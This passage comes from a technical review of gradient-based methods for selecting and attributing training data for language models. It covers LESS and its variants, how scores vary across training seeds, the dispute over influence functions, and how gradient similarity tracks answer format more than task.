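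Test scores were less regular. For Llama 2 7B, the bands nearest by gradient tended to give better scores on four of the five tests, but this tendency was weaker for some newer models. The band nearest by the embedding model also scored better than the band nearest by gradient on four of the five tests, despite its much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues divided the nearest gradient band into ten smaller ones, the loss still rose from one to the next, but the test scores hardly differed. Gradients may therefore help find a useful tenth of the pool, but the exact order within that tenth matters little.

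### Selection rules, budgets and pools

One weakness of LESS is its selection rule, which scores each candidate by its best match in the target set and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the Finnish example in a multilingual target set has closer matches than the Bengali one, most of the selected data may be matches for the Finnish one. A round-robin rule avoids this by picking the best remaining candidate for each target example in turn. With the same gradients, round-robin selection worked best for small subsets. For larger ones, the best rules were based on optimal transport, which spreads a fixed amount of weight from the target examples over nearby candidates. LESS's rule did worse than the others on three of the five tests.

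With round-robin selection, gradients gave the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Activations were best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on Codex. Nayak and colleagues tried subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, and the advantage over random selection generally shrank as the subsets grew. This is unsurprising, because selection takes the best matches first, and a larger random sample will contain more useful examples by chance.

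Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the subset closest to the target set can improve on a random one. Part of the bound shrinks as B^(−1/d), where B is the subset size and d is the number of dimensions of the representation. With 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this part by less than 0.04%, so it can't explain the shrinking advantage unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions. They consider this possible. With ten dimensions, the reduction would be 26%. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks.

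The ranking of the methods changed when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection that covers more mathematics, code and languages. Gradients still predicted the loss on the target set and gave the best scores on TyDiQA. On BBH, Codex and GSM8K, however, activations and embeddings often did as well or better, and no selection rule was consistently best. Random selection was competitive for larger subsets, since a random sample contains fewer bad examples when the pool has already been carefully curated.

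Data selection may also fail to improve performance on some targets. Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selections, either because it had nothing more to learn from the pool or because its original training data included test questions.

### Why loss and test score can part

Comparing gradients with the target set estimates a change in loss, but developers usually care about accuracy. Xia and colleagues noticed that a lower loss on the target examples did not always come with higher accuracy.

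One reason is that the loss averages over every token of the reference answer, while the test may check only the final result. Suppose the solution to a mathematics problem has 20 tokens, 19 for the wording and one for the answer. Model A gives each wording token a probability of 0.5 and the correct number 0.8, for an average loss of 0.67. Model B has learned the style of the reference solutions and gives each wording token 0.7, but it gives the correct number only 0.4. Its average loss is lower, at 0.38, even though it is half as likely to produce the correct number. Training examples with a similar style can therefore lower the loss without teaching any mathematics.

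The loss also measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct tokens before it. In a test, the model has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Scoring rules can also affect how selection methods compare. Nayak and colleagues used a version of MMLU-Pro that shows the model no solved examples. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *LESSER* that many fine-tuned models did not answer this version in the expected format, so the scores depended mainly on format. They retrained the models and put five solved examples in each prompt. With 5,000 or 10,000 training examples, gradient, activation and random selection then scored within 1.3 points of each other on every model. The earlier advantage of gradients on MMLU-Pro was probably due largely to answer format.

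Finally, the target set may be too small to represent the task. The GSM8K target set has eight problems, and data that lowers the loss on those eight may not help with the 1,319 test problems.

### Gradients from the output layer

Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing LESS's gradients for a pool of 197,000 examples takes about 1.6 times as much computation as fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the entire pool for two passes. For a single task, training on everything would therefore take less computation. LESS makes more sense for someone with many target tasks, who can reuse the stored gradients to select data for each additional task in less than a minute.

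LESSER, by Zhang and colleagues, is a version of LESS that needs less compute. It uses only the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's last activations into a probability for every possible next token. As in the last layer of an image classifier, this gradient consists of products of errors and activations. A forward pass provides both factors, so LESSER does not need a backward pass. It also uses the original model without a warm-up, so it needs one forward pass over the pool, while LESS needs a forward and a backward pass at each of four checkpoints. On one A100, LESSER takes about 3.2 hours, compared with 56 for LESS.

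Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using round-robin selection and three seeds. The results for the other methods come from Nayak and colleagues, except those on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the average score over the four models after training on 10,000 examples.

| Test | Random | LESS | LESSER | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 61.9 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 60.5 |
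| GSM8K | 50.6 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 54.8 |
| Codex | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| BBH | 56.3 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Average | 53.6 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 54.3 |

LESSER kept most of the small advantage that LESS had at this size. The advantage was larger with 1,000 examples, where LESS and LESSER both averaged 53.3 and random selection averaged 50.6. Gradients clearly beat both random selection and activations only on TyDiQA. RDS+ did best on GSM8K. LESS did worse than random selection on Codex, as Ivison and colleagues had also found.

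LESSER works without a warm-up, which is surprising because LESS did no better than random selection without one. Xia and colleagues used adapter gradients and a different pool and selection rule, so the warm-up may be necessary only for some kinds of gradient. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by running LESS without a warm-up in their own setting.

LESS and LESSER also select mostly different data. When each chose 5,000 examples for Llama 2 7B, only about 360 were in both sets, though chance would give about 130. To see why the results were still similar, Zhang and colleagues compared the full gradients of whole training batches. Any two batches from the same pool have fairly similar gradients, so they first subtracted the average gradient of a random batch. The median cosine was then 0.29 between LESS and LESSER batches, 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection, and 0.03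 between LESS and RDS+ batches. Apparently, many different sets of examples can push the model in a similar direction, so a selection method does not have to rank individual examples accurately.

The advantage also appears early in training. In fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which took about 80 steps, LESS and LESSER achieved more than 80% of their largest reduction in target loss within the first ten steps, while random selection achieved 35%. The scores describe the model near the start of fine-tuning and become less accurate as the model changes, so it makes sense that they help most early on.

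### Small models as stand-ins

Calculating the gradients with a smaller model, called a proxy, also saves computation. In the original LESS experiments, Llama 2 7B selected data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B about as well as those models did for themselves. Pythia models could select data for larger Pythia models, but for Llama 2 7B they did no better than random selection, or did worse. Nayak and colleagues found the same for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. But two SmolLM models with only 135 million parameters matched or beat random selection for Llama 2 7B on all five tests. There is no established way to tell in advance which small model will work.

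In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore make the proxy from the target model itself. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix W with the product of two thin ones, A and B. It chooses A and B to limit the errors that matter for the gradients, giving more weight to those that affect often-large inputs and outputs to which the loss is sensitive, whereas standard compression would simply make AB as close to W as possible. A short training stage then brings the proxy's gradients and predictions closer to the original model's.

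Chen and colleagues selected 5% of Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions, and averaged the resulting scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, selection with the model's own gradients gave 49.1. An IProX proxy with 2.5 billion parameters gave 49.0, one with 1.3 billion gave 47.5, and the ready-made Llama 3.2 1B gave 47.4. For Qwen3 4B, an IProX proxy with 1.5 billion parameters gave 64.2, and the ready-made Qwen3 1.7B gave 63.8.

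These differences are small, and the main comparisons include no random baseline, so it is unclear how much any of the selections helped. In some cases, the proxy's selection was better than the original model's. For Gemma 3 4B, the selections from all three IProX proxies were better, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models may find more generally useful data. But the proxies are designed to imitate the original model's scores, so there is no obvious reason they would improve on them, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

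The savings are also moderate. Building and using an IProX proxy for Llama 3.2 3B took 43 to 51 minutes, versus 90 minutes for the full model and 40 for the ready-made 1B model. Output-layer gradients save far more, but the two approaches have not been compared on the same task.

### Selecting problems for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, which a program or another model then scores. There is no reference answer whose loss could provide a gradient, so *GradAlign* (2026) uses the scores instead. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer j gets a reward Rⱼ. The gradient for the problem is

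g = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄) gⱼ

where R̄ is the average reward and gⱼ is the gradient of the ordinary loss on answer j. A step against g makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If three of four answers fail with a reward of 0 and one succeeds with a reward of 1, the successful answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all the answers get the same reward, the gradient is zero and the problem has nothing to teach at that moment. GradAlign selects the problems whose gradients have the highest cosine with the gradient for a set of target problems.

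Zhang and colleagues ran GradAlign with full gradients and with output-layer gradients. In their first test, they replaced the rewards for half of 512 mathematics problems with coin flips, then selected 128 of the 512. Random selection would include 64 corrupted problems on average. GradAlign's selection included 35 with full gradients and 38 with output-layer gradients. A common alternative, selecting problems that the model solves about half the time, included 111, because coin-flip rewards make any problem look like one that the model solves half the time.

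The second test targeted Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach another number. Only 12% of the 34,000 training problems were Countdown puzzles. After every ten training steps, each method scored 5,120 problems with the current model and chose 256 for the next ten steps, so the scores stayed fairly current. Both versions of GradAlign ended with the same accuracy on new puzzles. With output-layer gradients, the model took 15 steps to reach the accuracy that random selection reached after 50.

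This is a large saving in training steps, but the task was easy for a selection method. A filter based on wording could have picked out the Countdown problems, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare GradAlign with one. The results are also averages of only two runs.

Scoring took 63 minutes per round with full gradients and 18 minutes with output-layer gradients, not counting the time spent writing the answers. Unlike in instruction tuning, the two versions selected mostly the same problems (69% in the first round).

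## How much scores vary between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, because training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. The gradients differ between runs, and so do the scores computed from them. Deleting an example because of its score in one run makes sense only if another run would probably have given it a similar score.

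### Starting parameters, data order and checkpoints

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured some of these sources of variation separately. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s on 1,000 MNIST images and scored every training image against each of 200 test images. Then they repeated this, changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data. The table gives the average correlation between the scores from two runs and the share of the top-ranked tenth that the runs have in common, which would be 10% by chance.

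| Score | Correlation, new starting parameters | Correlation, new data order | Top tenth shared, new starting parameters | Top tenth shared, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 0.11 | 19% | 17% |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 26% | 33% |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 0.85 | 56% | 79% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.78 | 0.93 | 59% | 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.98 | 55% | 71% |

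K and Søgaard call all of these scores extremely sensitive to randomness. This is true of the leave-one-out effect and the influence function, whose values in two runs were almost unrelated. The other scores correlated fairly well between runs, but their top-ranked images changed much more than you would expect from those correlations. This is probably because there were only two classes. The cosine tends to be positive for training images of the test image's class and negative for the rest, so the scores from two runs can correlate well even when the ranking within each class changes.

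When the starting parameters changed, TracIn summed over several checkpoints was no more stable than the dot product at the final checkpoint, presumably because all checkpoints of a run share the same starting point. The idealised version of TracIn, which credits an example with the fall in loss at the steps that used it, was much more sensitive to data order, with a correlation of 0.35. *f-INE* gives an example in which only the order of two images of the digit 1 changed. One of them had a high influence if the network saw it early and a much lower one if it came later.

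Scores can be more stable in other settings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular-data models trained on artificially generated tables. On a scale where 1 is perfect stability across seeds and checkpoints, influence functions reached 0.85 and TracIn 0.80. Pooling the scores of all tables from the same generating process raised these figures to 0.91 and 0.84. The self-influence scores in Bejan and colleagues' experiments were also considerably more stable than the scores K and Søgaard measured.

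### How noise shrinks a cosine

Even within a single run, the cosine between two gradients can be close to zero although the examples come from closely related datasets. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, use a formula for this effect that goes back to Charles Spearman's work on correlations in 1904. Scale every gradient to length 1, and suppose that each gradient in dataset A is the sum of a direction μ_A, which the whole dataset shares, and noise η that is specific to the example:

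g = √c_A μ_A + √(1 − c_A) η

The noise averages to zero and is independent from one example to the next. Two different examples from A then have an expected cosine of c_A, which is called the coherence of the dataset. If we multiply out the dot product of an example from A and one from B, every term that contains noise averages to zero, which leaves

expected cosine = √(c_A c_B) × cos(μ_A, μ_B)

If the true cosine between the shared directions is 0.4 and the coherence is 0.04 in both datasets, a single pair of examples has an expected cosine of only 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016.

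Averaging the target gradients recovers part of the lost similarity. The dot product of a training example with the mean of 64 target gradients is still 0.016 on average, but the mean is much shorter than 1 because most of the noise cancels. Its length is about √(0.04 + 0.96/64) = 0.235, so the cosine rises to 0.016/0.235 = 0.068. With eight target examples, as in Nayak and colleagues' GSM8K target set, it would be 0.04. With an unlimited number it would be 0.08, since the noise in the training example remains. In this example, using only eight target examples therefore halves the achievable cosine, while using more than 64 adds little.

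The formula also implies that ranking candidates from several sources by cosine will favour the more uniform sources. If one source has a coherence of 0.01 and another has 0.04, examples from the first will have half the expected cosine with the target, even if the two sources' shared directions are equally close to it. Kim and colleagues correct for this by averaging over all pairs between 64 examples from each dataset and dividing by √(c_A c_B). This works for comparing datasets, but it can't remove the noise from a single example's score.

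A target set is also a random sample, so another sample would give different scores. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the gap between the influence scores of examples with different labels ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers drew for the evaluation, so even its sign was unreliable. Target sets for data selection are usually far smaller than 2,000 prompts.

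Compressing gradients by random projection adds another error. For a cosine, this error is typically about 1/√d when the compressed gradient has d numbers, which gives 0.09 for 128 numbers, 0.03 for 1,024, 0.011 for 8,192 and 0.008 for 16,384. With 128 numbers, the error would be larger than the expected cosine of 0.068 in the example above. With 16,384, it would be about a ninth of that cosine, but still half the 0.016 for a single pair. Xia and colleagues found that LESS selected somewhat worse data with 1,024 numbers than with 8,192, which is consistent with these figures.

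Projection is still much safer than keeping only part of the gradient. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a made-up word that a language model had learned to produce. An early version of the code kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens, none of them part of the made-up word. The later version randomly projected the whole gradient to the same number of entries.

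### Effects smaller than their own spread

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) is the most detailed study of how training noise affects the leave-one-out effect itself. Nguyen, Seo and Oh used very small datasets so they could examine every pair of training and test images. One dataset had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10.

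They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times on all the data, then ten times for each training image with that image left out. They took the last five checkpoints from each run, which gave 50 samples of the model with the image and 50 without. In one version of the experiment the ten runs had different starting parameters, and in the other they had the same starting parameters but different batches.

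For each pair of images, a statistical test compared the average effect with its spread and produced a p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the true average were zero. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
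|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Three digits | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The effect of removing one image was often smaller than its spread between training runs, and starting parameters caused more of this variation than batches did. Larger models were noisier. When only the batches varied, the mean p-value for the leave-one-out effect on the three digits was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.370 for the three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer with LoRA adapters, although the transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer network. Adding training data at first increased the variation, because the possible batches became more diverse, but eventually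 reduced it as the effect of each image became very small.

A few pairs of images had a clear effect in nearly every experiment. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the scores only for such pairs.

The test may exaggerate the noise. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, but the mean on CIFAR-10 was 0.692. This could be because the runs with and without an image began from the same ten sets of starting parameters, while the test computes the spread by comparing every run with every other. It therefore counts differences between starting points as noise, even though comparing each run with the one that shares its starting parameters would largely cancel them. Someone who retrains with the same seed might see a clearer effect, but it could still be specific to that seed.

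The average effects are more worrying for gradient scores than the p-values, because none of the scores correlated with the leave-one-out effect on the three digits, even when averaged over all the samples. The scores did correlate considerably with the effect of one additional training step on the image, which is what they are derived to estimate. The spread of the dot product and of the influence function also tracked the spread of the true effect fairly well, so a score that changes a lot between seeds is a sign that the effect may change too. But a stable score doesn't show that the effect is stable. On the three digits, the gradient cosine had a mean p-value of 0.003 while the true effect had one of 0.331, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as overconfident.

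### Stable scores for unstable effects

A score can be stable while the effect is unstable because the two come from different experiments. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that the gradient dot product and the influence function both approximate the difference between training a finished model a little further with an example and without it. They recommend averaging this difference over many data orders. In their experiments, first-order scores such as the dot product could predict the average well early in the further training, but became less accurate as it continued. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but were never as accurate as the first-order scores at their best.

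A small amount of further training ends near the parameters where it began, so randomness has little effect on the result. Retraining from scratch takes thousands of steps, over which even a tiny difference between runs can grow. Suppose the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one training image raises that loss by 0.001 on average. With independent seeds, the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 80,000 runs with the training image and 80,000 without it. The gradient dot product of the two images might still be almost the same in every run, because each network has learned similar features and makes similar errors on these images.

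A stable score could be a good estimate of the average effect, but its stability isn't evidence that it is. Ranking texts by length, for example, gives exactly the same order in every run, whatever effect the texts have. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this literature that, in general, researchers should define the quantity of interest separately from the method that estimates it.

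The average effect across runs may not be what matters. *f-INE* compares two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who trains once will probably benefit only from removing the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best one is better off removing the second.

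Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution and estimate how an example changes the whole distribution. In a small regression problem, the example that mattered most overall was a neighbour of the one that shifted the average prediction most. Removing this neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also found MNIST images that mainly affected the variance, and confirmed this by retraining. An ordinary influence ranking would miss such examples, but finding them could help someone who wants more repeatable training results.

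### The dispute over influence functions

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) popularized the claim that influence functions are unreliable for neural networks. Its simplest experiments used Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, and networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. They compared influence estimates with the results of removing a flower and continuing to train. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width increased from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell with depth. On larger datasets, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the test example. For ImageNet, even the measured effects of retraining were noisy.

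K and Søgaard found that influence function scores barely correlate between random seeds, and that small changes to the damping constant change the scores a lot.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the validation procedure was partly at fault. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the accuracy of the estimates, and they note that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They had two further objections:

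- Rank correlation can be misleading. In one of their examples it was about 0.85 both for estimates that closely followed the true changes in loss and for estimates that deviated from them considerably.
- Continuing from the trained parameters is a doubtful substitute for retraining. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after the removal of an example. On MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the network had left the solution around which the influence function is calculated.

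The reply weakens the claim about width and depth on Iris, though the replication was not exact. For example, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The reply does not show that influence functions work for larger models, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only the smallest network showed a significant correlation between estimated and measured effects. Epifano and colleagues point out that one example carries 1/150 of the data's weight on Iris but only 1/60,000 on MNIST, so removing one from MNIST may have almost no effect to predict.

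They conclude that the flawed tests do not show influence functions to be inaccurate. This is fair, but the tests don't show them to be accurate either. Bae and colleagues found that the formula estimates a different quantity from retraining, which explains much of the disagreement. Whether the formula is wrong or estimates something else matters little to a developer who plans to delete an example and train again.

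### Averaging over seeds

The simplest remedy is to train several models and average their scores. K and Søgaard did this with two separate groups of 20 models and compared the two averages. Averaging raised the overlap between the top-scoring tenths from 58% to 87% for the gradient dot product and from 62% to 89% for the cosine. The overlap rose only from 17% to 26% for the leave-one-out effect and stayed at 29% for the influence function.

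The reasoning behind the formula for noisy cosines predicts how much averaging should help. If the scores from two single runs have a correlation of r, two averages of k runs each should have a correlation of

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Averaging scores over training runs works best when single runs already agree fairly well. For the dot product, the correlation between two single runs was 0.76, so averages of 20 runs should correlate at 0.98, and the measured value was 0.96. For the influence function, the correlation between single runs was 0.008, so averages of 20 runs should correlate at only 0.14. Reaching 0.9 would take more than 1,000 runs, if the runs share any signal at all.

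K and Søgaard also tested whether the averaged scores were useful. They added a small mark to some training images of one class and labeled them as the other class, so that the network learned to respond to the mark. On MNIST, all the averaged scores ranked the altered images as more influential than clean ones for marked test images. On a set of handwritten letters, only the averaged TracIn and cosine scores did. The main drawback of averaging is that it requires training 20 models, which few developers could afford for a large language model, although they could train several small adapters.

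### Testing for significance within one run

*f-INE* is designed to account for randomness without running additional seeds for every example. It measures how easily one could tell from the gradients whether an example was present. At many points during training, it computes the average dot product between the test example's gradient and the gradients in each of two random batches, only one of which includes the suspect example. It subtracts the same measurement on a second model to remove trends that all training runs share. This gives one set of numbers for batches with the suspect example and another for batches without it.

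If the two sets overlap completely, the example makes no detectable difference. Otherwise, a threshold can separate them with some error rate on each side. The method converts these error rates into the distance between the centers of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. For example, error rates of 16% on both sides correspond to a distance of 2. The score is the largest distance, positive or negative, over all thresholds.

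The researchers added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to an instruction dataset and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it. The first 20% of the *f-INE* ranking contained over 60% of the slanted examples, compared with 44% for LESS. One slanted example was a story about Biden's childhood with only a few critical remarks. It scored 0.04 with LESS, because the average similarity hardly differed between batches with and without the story. It scored 2.64 with *f-INE*, because some batches without the story had a much higher similarity than any batch with it.

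Across three seeds, *f-INE* scores varied 64% less than LESS scores, relative to their average size. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. LESS averages can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large, whereas *f-INE* always uses the largest distance it finds and so rarely gives a score near zero. The checkpoints for each model also all come from one run, so they are not independent samples of the results other seeds would give. The better detection of slanted examples is therefore stronger evidence for *f-INE* than the lower variation.

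### Preferring gradients that agree

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use the disagreement between seeds to choose training data without a target set. They attach five adapters with different random starting parameters to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and train them for two passes over the data. Each example gets the score

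((G₁ − G₂) / G₁) × (1 / V₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are its average gradient lengths in the first and second pass, and V₂ is the variance of the length across the five adapters in the second. A high score means that the example's gradient shrank during training, which suggests that the model learned something from it, and that all the adapters agree on its length.

The experiments used 5%, 10% or 15% of two instruction datasets to fine-tune Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Language models then compared their answers with those of a model trained on all the data. In 19 of 24 cases, the method did at least as well as both random selection and Superfiltering, which ranks examples by their difficulty for a small model. Leaving out the variance usually made the results worse. When people compared the answers, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 10% of Alpaca won 44 times against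 the one trained on all of it, lost 37 times and tied 19 times. The difference is too small to show that the selected data was better, but the result suggests that the other 90% added little.

Yuan and colleagues did not check whether other seeds would select the same examples. Their score also depends on the scale of the gradients. Suppose two examples have gradient lengths that fall by the same percentage and vary by 10% between adapters, but one gradient is ten times as long as the other. The longer one has a hundred times the variance, so its score is a hundred times lower. The method may therefore be choosing partly by gradient length when it appears to be choosing by agreement.

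### Ranking by gradient length alone

Nautiyal's study includes a direct check for this problem, which ranks the data by gradient length without using a target. If this ranking does as well as one based on comparison with the target, the comparison is not evidence that gradient direction matters.

The study trained Qwen2.5 1.5B by reinforcement learning, with four answers to each prompt. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model received a bonus for some answers that contained the made-up word "QZXBT", but only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. It learned to produce this word in response to prompts that contained "frobnitz", but how often it did so varied across the three seeds, at 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. In a similar earlier setup, the answers that had received the bonus helped cause the habit, since removing them weakened it and removing as many random answers did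 not.

BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's set of evaluation tools, first ranked whole training steps and measured what share of the top-ranked answers had received the bonus. A second test compared pairs of new answers to the same prompt and measured how often the one with the made-up word ranked higher, after correcting for the probability the model assigned to each answer. Random ranking would score 0.5 on this test.

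| Seed | Steps: chance | Steps: best target comparison | Steps: length only | Answers: gradient direction | Answers: length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Gradient comparison scored four times better than chance, but gradient length alone (the length-only column) did slightly better on two of the three seeds. The high score therefore does not by itself show that gradient comparison worked. As in GradAlign, a prompt whose answers all get the same reward contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with bonus answers also had larger gradients. Among steps with a gradient above zero, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. This was partly unavoidable, because all answers in a step shared one gradient.

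For single answers, the conclusion changed with the seed. Length worked on seed 0, direction on seed 1, and both on seed 2. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to beat both chance and length, and it did not clearly do so on any seed. Even without retraining, a new set of answers from the seed 1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is below the first set's 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700. An interval calculated from one set of answers can therefore be much too narrow.

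One signal did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal found that the gradient of only the tokens that make up "QZXBT" had a cosine of between 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from the same word in real answers. In the gradient of a whole answer, the other tokens apparently obscure this signal. The study covers one small model and one artificial habit, and the link between gradient length and reward is specific to this kind of reinforcement learning. The control is still easy to apply elsewhere, since anyone who has computed the gradients can also compute their lengths.

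## Scores that follow answer format, wording and length

Averaging scores over several training runs reduces the randomness from each run, but it does not help if the same wrong examples score high in every run. Suppose a developer wants to improve a model at science and uses a few multiple-choice science questions as the target set. The highest-scoring training examples might teach science, or they might only teach the model to answer with a single letter. Both kinds of example would lower the loss on the target set, so averaging over more runs would not distinguish them.

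LESS selected an English example for a Bengali reading question, and both call for a short answer from a passage, so they share a format as well as a skill. Xia and colleagues argued that LESS goes "beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that require similar reasoning, but it could have matched this pair partly by format.

### Similar texts and similar gradients

Gradient similarity differs from similarity of meaning. *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared two cosines for each of 500 sentence pairs, one between text embeddings and one between the gradients of Llama 2 7B, and found little correlation. Noise may explain part of this, because the gradient cosine of a single pair is a poor measure of what the two texts have in common.

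In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training data on seven language models and found almost no rank correlation between gradient scores and text-embedding scores. They also read some of the examples that each method ranked as most similar. Examples with similar gradients often had the same structure or called for the same kind of response, even when they shared few keywords. For instance, refusals often appeared next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. Activations and text embeddings also produced some of these groupings.

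Sridharan and colleagues also clustered 12,000 examples from finance, story writing, programming and mathematics by their gradients. Some clusters matched a subject, such as one with many words like "stock" and "tax", but others mixed subjects, such as one that combined "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". The mathematics examples seem to have split between a cluster full of typesetting commands for formulas and one with words like "matrix" and "loop". Sridharan and colleagues interpret the clusters as skills, but differences in notation could produce the same split.

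The clusters were still useful. With a separate adapter for each cluster, Llama 2 7B reached 59.1% accuracy on the mixed data, compared with 53.3% for clusters based on text embeddings, though the number of clusters also differed.

### The same questions in seven answer formats

In most benchmarks, task and format go together, so comparing existing datasets cannot show which of them the gradients follow. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which belong to three classes:

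- a judgement, answered with True/False or Yes/No
- a choice among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- an answer in JSON, a notation for structured data

This gave 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed gradients for 64 examples from each, using only the loss on the answer. They left out the word-embedding and output-layer parameters so that shared answer words such as "True" could not create similarity directly. They then averaged the gradient cosines between datasets and corrected them for the noise in single gradients.

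Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format. It was near 0 for the same benchmark in formats from different classes, about the same as for datasets that shared neither task nor format class. Changing the labels within a class had little effect on the cosine, so A–D questions also scored as similar to W–Z questions. Sharing a format raised the cosine more than sharing a task at every stage of training that Kim and colleagues tested, from early pretraining checkpoints to finished chat models.

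A mathematics problem requires much the same calculation whether the model must pick an option or judge a proposed answer, yet the gradients for the two versions showed no measurable similarity. This is strong evidence against taking a high score as a sign that two examples require the same skill.

The task still matters when the format stays the same. The correction divides by each dataset's similarity to itself, so every dataset has a corrected cosine of 1 with itself. For two datasets with the same format but different tasks, the corrected cosine is about 0.4. Gradients might therefore rank a pool by task quite well if all its answers had the same format.

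The answers in this experiment were also very short. When the whole answer is "B", much of what the model can get wrong is the format. In a 200-word solution, the content can affect the gradient more. Kim and colleagues did not test long answers.

### Formats in the data that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues then examined the data that Xia and colleagues released, which contains 13,533 selected examples for each target. They sorted the answers by format, using rules that matched a human reader's sorting on 27 of 30 examples. Each target's own format was more common in the examples selected for it than in the pool. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

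| Target test | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

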